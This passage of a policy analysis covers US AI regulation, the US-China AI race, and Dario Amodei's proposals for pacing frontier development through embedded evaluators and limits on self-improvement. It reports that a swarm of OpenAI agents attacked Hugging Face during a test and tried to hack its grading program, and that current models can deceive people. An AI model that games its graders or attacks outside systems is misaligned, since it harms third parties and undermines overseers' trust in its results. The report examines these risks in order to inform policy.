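State legislators passed AI laws without waiting for Congress, including California's transparency act of September 2025. Supporters of the China argument have tried several times to override such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and its companion article, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), describe the main attempts.

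| Date | Attempt | What it did or became |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money |
| March 2026 | White House framework for legislation | Asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
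| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement | Would treat state laws like Colorado's as void where they conflict with federal regulation; the commission asked for comments |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | Would stop states from adding certain safety duties; a sponsor has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand |

None of these had become a statute by the end of November 2026. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the December order relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding.

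In March 2026 Speaker Johnson said that America would win the AI race if government resisted "the siren song of control", and called for a single national framework to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would bar states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

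Then in November voters gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. Later that month Trahan published a revised outline of the bill with what she called "floor preemption", under which the federal law sets a minimum and states may demand more.

The argument appears to have persuaded the White House far more than Congress. The Senate vote is weak evidence of senators' views on frontier models, though, because a ten-year ban on state AI laws would have affected many other subjects, and senators could oppose it without having any view on China. Republicans in the states have objected too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December that states should keep their authority over matters such as children's safety and fraud, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). "Three years is a lifetime in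 AI," he said of the proposed federal override.

Pressure on individual states has had mixed results. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked him to veto it. The association warned him about fragmented regulation, an objection that does not depend on competition with China.

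Supporters of this argument have an easier task at the federal level, because they only have to prevent a law from passing. The Associated Press noted that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed in Congress for years.

### Would leading in AI be decisive?

The claim that AI leadership brings lasting power is most plausible if AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI. A lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking, and a country that fell behind might never catch up. Bessent's fear that China could "pull away" is consistent with this scenario.

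Earlier technologies give this view less support. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but could not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, but the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit and still lost the race to the Moon.

In the Plan, the White House measures success by the size of a country's AI ecosystem, which depends on how many people use its models as well as how good the best one is. By that measure, the American lead is less clear. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, citing Fortune, reports that Chinese open models made up 41 percent of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a larger share than American models. She also reports one company's finding that some Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks, at roughly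 a fifth of the cost of American models. American models keep their advantage on the most complex tasks.

The Plan also says that slow adoption now holds AI back more than any shortage of models. It lists distrust and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk reduction among the causes. If that is right, some safety rules could help the United States win the race as the Plan defines it.

### Would safety rules cost much speed?

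How much a safety rule slows AI development depends on the rule. A moratorium would stop work for as long as it lasted. A duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents mainly takes staff time, and a company can usually do that work while it trains the next model. Johnson's warning about a moratorium is therefore weak evidence about the laws that states have passed. The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and these cover far more than the safety of frontier models.

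The trade group's chief economist has also estimated that overriding state laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those are right, it concerns how quickly businesses would use AI, not how quickly American developers would build more capable models.

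Conflicting state rules do impose costs. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, told the December panel that they weigh most heavily on small businesses, some of which might withdraw services from certain states. He said the goal was a consistent national standard, not preemption for its own sake. A strict standard would meet that goal as well as a weak one.

### Would China use the gap?

Amodei accepts this step of the argument, so he would limit a slowdown among democracies to what the American lead allows. Chinese developers have shown they can follow closely with fewer chips, and an American law would not require them to wait.

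Chinese companies' progress may depend partly on American models, however. On the day of Bessent's Breitbart remarks, American security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American frontier models. Bessent calls this practice, known as distillation, stealing and treats it as a reason to restrict China further. The practice also suggests that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and might slow down too. They could still close part of the gap, because they would have more time to learn from existing models.

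Chinese commentators reject the idea that the AI race can have a winner. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the state-run Global Times that American worries about China were pushing safety and long-term risks aside (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The article's main point is that a country that won the race would still face the shared dangers of AI. None of its sources said that China would slow down if the United States did, and one, the industry analyst Ma Jihua, said that the United States could not constrain China's progress.

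### What follows if Bessent is right about the stakes

If a Chinese victory really would be as bad as a disaster, the only good outcome is an American victory with a safe system. The probability of that outcome is the chance that the United States wins multiplied by the chance that its system is safe. If those chances are 90 and 80 percent, the probability is 72 percent.

Now suppose that slowing down makes the American system 95 percent likely to be safe but cuts the chance of winning to 80 percent. The probability of the good outcome rises to 76 percent, so slowing down is better. If the chance of winning fell to 70 percent, the probability would be about 67 percent, and racing would be better. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, and even at the highest level of enmity, slowing down is worthwhile if it raises the chance of safety by a larger proportion than it reduces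 the chance of winning.

Trump, Bessent and Johnson have emphasised the stakes, but their conclusion follows only if slowing down would lose the US much of its lead or add little safety.

### Public opinion

An NBC News poll found that 70 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026), which cites the Spanish news agency EFE. In NBC's exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

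People who worry about AI may still not want to slow it down, particularly if China might catch up as a result. Some opposition to AI also has local causes. Associated Press describes complaints in both parties about the farmland, water and electricity that data centres use, and voters who object for those reasons may have no opinion about how companies test their models.

Local opposition to data centres could still slow American developers by limiting the compute they can build. In late August Trump warned that the backlash risked giving China the upper hand, and Bloomberg's reporters thought Bessent's remarks at the Breitbart event were aimed at the same opponents.

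## The view that a longer American lead would make caution affordable

Dario Amodei of Anthropic agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, but draws a different conclusion. He sees the American lead as time that companies could spend on safety, and he wants tighter restrictions on China to give them more of it. He made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and extended it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November.

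### The argument step by step

Amodei starts from the claim that AI capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to control them. He writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He also points to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could hijack computers across the entire internet.

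Amodei concludes that companies should pace their development of AI. They would keep training models but take enough time to align each one (make it behave as its developers intend) and guard it against misuse, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four uses for the time: better day-to-day operations, alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing.

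In passages quoted by Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei says that a slowdown in democracies is "limited by the lead" they hold over China. If they slow by more than that, he says, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that those projects would run the risks American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided a disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

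If the length of the American lead limits how much caution is possible, a longer lead allows more. Amodei therefore wants the United States and its allies to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop chip smuggling and remote rental, crack down on unauthorised distillation, and protect model weights from theft. Kumari reports that Amodei believes these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

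Amodei's limit matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula, s = Δ/e, when enmity is 1 (s is the leader's caution, Δ its lead, and e enmity). The leader can then slow by exactly its lead, because it must stay ahead of a rival that takes no precautions. With enmity at 0.5, the leader could slow by twice its lead, because the rival would also find some caution worthwhile. The limit therefore depends heavily on whether Chinese developers would be "unpaced".

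The timescales in the argument are also hard to reconcile. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The extra year or two he hopes for would use up all of that lead, so the rest has to come from a longer lead or slower Chinese progress. If restrictions take three to five years to lengthen the lead, most of the gain will arrive after the 6 to 12 months in which he fears a dangerous swarm. In the short run, his plan depends on Chinese developers slowing down too, whether by agreement or because they have less to copy.

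### The three stages

In the first stage, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, employee-level access. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. This stage comes first because companies that promise one another to slow down need a way to check that the others are doing so.

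In the second stage, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law is an obstacle. Amodei favours checkpoints that would require companies to show evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying a model that had reached a certain capability. He also considers caps on compute and on the use of AI in AI research, but thinks companies could get round them more easily.

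Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Without this second stage, a company that slowed down by six months would probably be overtaken by another American company before a Chinese one caught up.

The third stage is coordination with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Amodei describes four levels, each harder than the one before:

1. a ban on especially dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons with AI
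2. safety tests before models are released
3. limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement
4. limits on the overall pace of AI development.

He would accept an agreement only if each side could verify it, or if it were too narrow for cheating to bring a decisive military advantage. He offers the Soviet-American SALT agreements, which capped missiles, as a model for the third level. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article, objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem, but Beijing and Washington would each have to admit inspectors the other trusted.

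### The principles for legislation in Part 2

In the second essay, Amodei says that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
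| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release, and report serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and let regulators block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier company to admit them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help to build later ones, except in safety work |
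| Pacing | Block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match |

The essay gives no values for the thresholds, which Amodei would leave to a qualified agency. He opposes what OpenAI asked for in 2025 on two points. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and he says companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which Amodei backs for restraining China.

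Anthropic has taken some of these steps itself, though Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. It has delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop altogether, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude might take AI to the level that worries him, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The legal minimum that Amodei proposes would add about a year or more, which makes it considerably stronger than what Anthropic has adopted.

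### The race to the top

Amodei justifies building frontier models, despite the dangers he describes, with what he calls the "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and then uses competition to spread them. Companies usually compete on capability and price, but they also compete for staff, customers and good publicity, and a reputation for safety can help with all three.

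Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people who join Anthropic are attracted by some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the example. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks it could mislead rival companies. Candidates who want to appear to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, and rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Better evidence comes from the week of the first essay, when OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, though OpenAI also had to answer for an attack by its own agents.

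A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but Amodei acknowledges that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so companies that copied them would still be unsafe, and the whole field would be moving faster. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

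The race to the top probably has less effect on Chinese developers. American companies compete with one another for much of the same staff, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more and more of China's top AI researchers stay in China to work. The race to the top might persuade OpenAI to adopt a precaution, but it gives DeepSeek much less reason to do so.

### Who agreed

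People inside the AI companies supported pacing before Amodei's essay appeared. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief. Critics called the signatories naive about China and said the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Amodei's essay adopted the statement's aim, but it made international coordination the last stage and added the condition about the lead.

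Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, expressed support soon after the essay appeared, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The New Indian Express article points out that none of the three named a rate of progress they would accept, so their endorsements required nothing of them. It also says that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company had phoned Trump in August and stopped a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories.

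The agreement among chief executives has so far produced one concrete result, the embedded evaluators. In late September the White House and several companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, calls for similar steps across the industry.

### Whether any lead would be long enough

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Amodei as wanting democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He also wants them to give up some of that lead for the sake of caution. A government that took the first aim literally would never slow down, because every month of caution shortens the lead.

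Bauschard (2026) makes this objection in *The Race to What?* as someone who doubts that AI leadership means much. He accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead is in, how large it must be and how long it must last. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more of its factories and schools. In his view, a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could launch cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. Amodei doesn't explain how a few months' advantage in models would lead to military domination, which would also require factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers.

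Bauschard also says that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control, but when discussing China assumes that it will obey its owners. That is a little unfair, since Amodei warns that the Chinese projects would run alignment risks too.

One reply is that Amodei's rule only limits how much companies can slow down, so they could begin now without waiting for a longer lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is well within even a six-month lead. Mowshowitz, who wants far more caution than Amodei, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

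A second reply is that slowing down may shrink the American lead less than it seems to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, argues that if American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would go roughly six months without new models to learn from.

These replies justify a modest slowdown, but they don't establish how long the lead must be to justify a bigger one. To settle that, a government would have to decide in advance which capabilities it must stay ahead in and how much of the lead it would give up for a given gain in safety. Amodei's essays specify neither, so an official who opposes any slowdown can accept his whole argument and still claim that the lead is too short.

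### Whether the restrictions make agreement harder

Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might convince Beijing that its time to act was running out. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, said that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile laggard that is still fairly capable gambles on technology it does not understand.

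The restrictions may also undermine the third stage of Amodei's plan. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV's source that if the United States wanted cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls and Entity List designations. Chinese state media dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold China back. Shultz argues that Amodei is inflaming tensions with the country the United States most needs to work with on catastrophic risks. The New Indian Express article concludes from Roussel and colleagues' model that a laggard stops racing when it comes to see a disaster as worse, not when it has fewer chips. It notes that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

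This objection is weak under Amodei's assumptions, because if Chinese projects would take no precautions anyway, more hostility cannot make them less careful. Shultz replies that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. If Chinese developers do take precautions that slow them down, greater hostility could lead them to drop some.

Narrow agreements may need little goodwill. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents while American chip controls were in force, and Amodei praised the agreement. This is evidence that restrictions don't rule out cooperation at the lowest level, though a hotline requires neither side to give anything up.

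Supporters could also argue that the restrictions give Washington something to trade, since China wants them lifted. But Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out the concession Beijing has asked for.

### Whether Anthropic gains from its own proposals

NDTV reports that cheaper Chinese models threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want its Chinese rivals restricted, and it has repeatedly asked for this. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company urged tighter export controls because Chinese companies were closing the gap through distillation. Shultz considers distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a security threat. It can be both, because if copying shortens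 the lead, it also leaves less time for the safety work Amodei wants to do.

Other critics think the domestic rules would help Anthropic too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply with them. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that the plan would also undermine American open-weight models, because it calls for owners to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, and they can't do that once the weights are public. Leavy thinks this would widen China's existing lead in open-weight models.

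Amodei answers the first complaint by saying that the law would exempt smaller companies, but he has no such answer for a frontier developer that wants to publish its weights. Some of his proposals, including the waiting periods and continued liability, would also cost Anthropic money. The New Indian Express article adds that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them.

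So far, investors don't seem to expect caution to hurt Anthropic much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that its shares had recently fallen below their $83 IPO price but rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Part 2 appeared. Share prices move for many reasons, but the shares would probably have fallen if investors had thought the six-week delay would do serious damage.

A more practical worry is whether the evaluators are independent. Bank supervisors work for the government, which can fine a bank, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects the evaluators either to earn as much as Anthropic's staff, with money from people invested in the company, or to earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act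 as an evaluator.

Karpf also accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself, which doesn't fit either essay. In the first, Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace, and in the second he asked Congress to require embedded evaluators. This would stop a company from sending its evaluators away, but the evaluators would be independent only if someone other than the company chose and paid them.

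## The view that American restrictions make AI less safe

Amodei and the Trump administration disagree about slowing down, but both want to hold back Chinese AI. Critics of the restrictions think this is dangerous because it is splitting the two countries' AI industries. They say the split leaves each government knowing less about what the other is building and less willing to believe the other's warnings. In terms of the race models, the critics think the restrictions add more danger by raising enmity than they remove by lengthening the lead.

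### Three groups with different aims

Chinese officials object to the restrictions mainly as an attack on China's economy. He Yongqian, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, said in June 2026 that Washington had abused export controls "under the pretext of national security" and damaged Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). State newspapers also object on safety grounds. Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI*, an editorial on Amodei's first essay, predicted that cutting China out of the global industry would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, so the experts it quotes are weak evidence of what Chinese scholars in general think.

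Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and also wants the United States to win the AI competition. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees on 1 December 2026 that winning was "imperative for our national security", according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He thinks the way to win is to have the rest of the world build on American technology. President Trump has sided with Huang on chip sales, against lawmakers and parts of his own administration, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026).

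The third group consists of analysts outside government and the chip industry. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, made a detailed case for this view in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2025. Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, blames both governments. His *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026) describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would be safer if they held back, but each speeds up for fear that the other will.

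### Pushing China towards its own chips

Huang argues that when Washington blocks American chips, it gives Huawei a "protected home market" where it can grow and develop rival standards to export. He compares this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States mistakenly gave up leadership to China. If other countries depend on American chips, he says, the US government has more power to decide who gets the most advanced technology.

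Whoever supplies the chips may also find it easier to check how buyers use them. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require non-American cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips for US government audits. Washington could not demand anything similar from Huawei's customers in China. If the two governments ever agreed to limit training, the United States would also find it harder to verify the agreement without knowing how many chips China was making.

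This leverage exists only if Washington might cut off the chip supply, and that possibility gives China a reason to make its own chips. A promise never to cut off the supply would remove much of that reason, but also most of the leverage. Even with such a promise, Chinese customers would have a motive to look elsewhere, because Huang wants American customers to get the best chips first and in larger numbers.

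He also thinks the controls don't stop China from building strong models. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had trained its Mythos model on an ordinary amount of computing power, and that China had computing power in abundance. According to a summary by bsbarkur (2026), in *YouTube Research*, he said Chinese companies could make up for older chips by linking more of them together, because they had plenty of energy. He added that "turning them into an enemy" was probably not the way to create a safe world.

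The more China needs Nvidia's chips, the more leverage Washington has, but the more each sale helps Chinese developers catch up. If China already has enough compute, selling it the chips would do little harm and give Washington little leverage. Huang's argument is strongest in between, where Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips for their cost and software but could manage without them.

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and key materials by 2025. Beijing also discouraged H20 purchases in 2025, which suggests that lifting the controls now might win back few customers.

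Critics can answer that many Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips, whatever their government wanted, until the controls made that choice risky. Triolo cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as effectively accepting that the controls sped up China's progress. That is one person's judgement, but researchers can test it by comparing Chinese chip output and investment with the trend before the controls, though they cannot observe whether China would have built safer AI if it had kept relying on American chips.

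### Cutting contact between researchers

Triolo's second argument is that Chinese developers are more likely to adopt safeguards if they take part in the same safety discussions as American companies. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have released strong models, in some cases without the safeguards that companies such as Anthropic use to prevent models from helping with biological or nuclear weapons. Triolo wants Chinese companies to join the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading American developers cooperate on safety.

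He says that American blacklists make it harder for several leading Chinese AI organisations to take part in international conferences. In the spring of 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese institutions met in Singapore and produced a shared list of priorities for safety research, but no leading Chinese AI company attended.

Researchers could check part of this argument by tracking who attends conferences and who writes papers together. Establishing why a company stayed away would be harder. American export rules do not cover published research, and Chinese academics and safety researchers went to Singapore while the chip controls were in force. A company might instead stay home to protect its secrets, or because its government wanted it to.

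Blacklists can discourage contact that the law allows. After the Commerce Department listed Huawei in May 2019, the IEEE, an international association of engineers, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the department clarified the rules. Clearer guidance might therefore reduce the harm without any change to the chip controls.

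China puts up barriers too. It blocked Google's search engine and Facebook years before the chip controls, and it blocks ChatGPT. This weakens the claim that American policy caused the separation, although OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to offer their services in China. But blocking a chatbot does not stop safety researchers from meeting, and Chinese developers have made some safety commitments.

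Triolo goes further and says that American policy has blocked, and will continue to block, an international safety regime. The later agreement on an AI incident hotline is evidence against the strongest form of this claim.

Huang has made a similar case for contact, saying that about half the world's AI researchers are in China (Fortune, 2025). In *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, the security writer Daniel Miessler recalls that when Patel asked about China using the best chips against the United States, Huang suggested that researchers on both sides work it out together. Miessler rejects this because he thinks China is stealing whatever it can. The risk of theft depends on what the researchers share, since cooperation on testing models would reveal less than cooperation on building them.

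### Making safety look like a pretext

In September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, Chinese commentators treated the two positions as one policy. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes three experts who thought both were meant to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry analyst, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute under the Commerce Ministry, blamed American zero-sum thinking.

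Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made a milder comment on the government's behalf, telling reporters that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper AI governance. China Daily, another state newspaper, wrote that a safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

The commentators are right that Amodei and Johnson both want to stay ahead of China, and American officials have encouraged suspicion by saying that one reason for the controls is to widen the American lead.

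But Amodei and Johnson want very different domestic policies. Amodei wants a law that could stop an American company from training a model, while Johnson told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down. Anthropic's delay to its next model is short, but it is evidence against his prediction.

Global Times had interpreted an earlier dispute similarly. In June 2026 Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of the largest known campaign to distill its Claude models. In February it had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported a response from Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company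 SenseTime, who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". He said that the whole industry used distillation and that Chinese companies obtained their data lawfully.

Tian's first point is true, but the accusation concerns fake accounts, and he gave no evidence about them. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment. Chen and Zhang also point out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of using their books without permission. That settlement makes Anthropic an awkward accuser, but it is not evidence of what Alibaba did. Anthropic could settle more of the dispute by letting an outside body examine its account records.

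Nobody can directly check whether Americans who warn about AI are sincere, but suspicion of their motives does not so far seem to have led Chinese institutions to dismiss the danger. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards agency and its internet regulator have warned that AI may go beyond human control. If Chinese regulators already accept the risk, the suspicion probably does more harm to negotiations than to China's own safety work.

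American restrictions may also make each side less willing to accept criticism of its systems. When Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI in October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry replied that Chinese companies were committed to safe and reliable services, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A shared testing method would give the two governments a more useful subject for debate.

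### Rewarding haste before the next restriction

Washington has changed its chip policy several times since April 2025, so a Chinese developer cannot know how long it will have access to American technology. It therefore has a reason to buy chips and start training sooner. A developer that rents chips abroad might skip pauses for testing so that it can finish a training run in the 90 days before the November rule's licensing deadline.

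The incentive is stronger if Chinese companies cannot influence when the next restriction comes. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that Chen Hong of East China Normal University said domestic political pressure and rivalry between departments had produced a hasty rule in November. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, also attributed the rule to a domestic cause, the controversy surrounding Huang, who had just resigned over a personal scandal and has since returned. If they are right, taking more care over safety would not protect a Chinese company from the next rule.

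John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, defended the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, so Chinese companies had some warning, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The advance payments that Alibaba's subsidiary Apex reportedly made fit the argument, but customers also pay in advance to reserve scarce chips.

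Researchers could check whether chip orders and training runs increase after each new restriction is announced. The link to safety is harder to establish because a developer can train a model early and still test it properly before release, and companies publish little about how long they test. Any rush would also be temporary if the restriction works, because the developer would then have less compute and have to slow down.

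Triolo, like FP Analytics, fears a more dangerous kind of haste, in which a government believes its rival is close to human-level AI and attacks before it is too late. He adds that each government might by then have steered compute to one or two companies, which would become targets. No one can test this scenario in advance, and the risk depends more on how decisive officials expect AI to be than on any particular export rule.

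### What the critics stand to gain

Nvidia has the most obvious interest. Huang said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The economics writer Noah Smith notes that Huang wants to sell more of the chips he is defending, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls him an unreliable narrator. Nvidia has recently softened its position. The day before Huang's testimony, it said it trusted Congress and the administration to limit which chips go to countries of concern and how many, and it supported a law to authorise the remote-access rule. Huang maintained his argument about Huawei but told the committees that national security must set the limits on sales.

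Chinese officials have an interest in ending the restrictions whether or not they affect safety. Capri thinks that Beijing, like Washington, puts its economic and strategic interests ahead of AI safety, and that it uses the United Nations to promote Chinese standards and companies. None of the experts in Qi's article offered a limit on Chinese developers in return for an end to American controls.

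Triolo has less at stake than Nvidia, though consultants on Chinese technology also benefit when trade continues. He proposes that the whole industry move towards publishing model weights so that outsiders can see what developers have built, but developers could not recall a dangerous model once its weights were public.

He also suggests that Washington build trust by relaxing controls on chips used for running models. The return of the H20 showed that Beijing will not necessarily welcome more chips. But Washington had asked for nothing on safety in exchange, so the episode doesn't show whether China would accept limits on AI in return for looser chip controls.

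## The view that the race with China is exaggerated

Some researchers argue that China threatens the American lead in AI less than some Americans fear, or that its leaders are not trying to be first to build superhuman AI. If these researchers are right, the United States has more room for caution than its officials believe.

### No lead seems long enough

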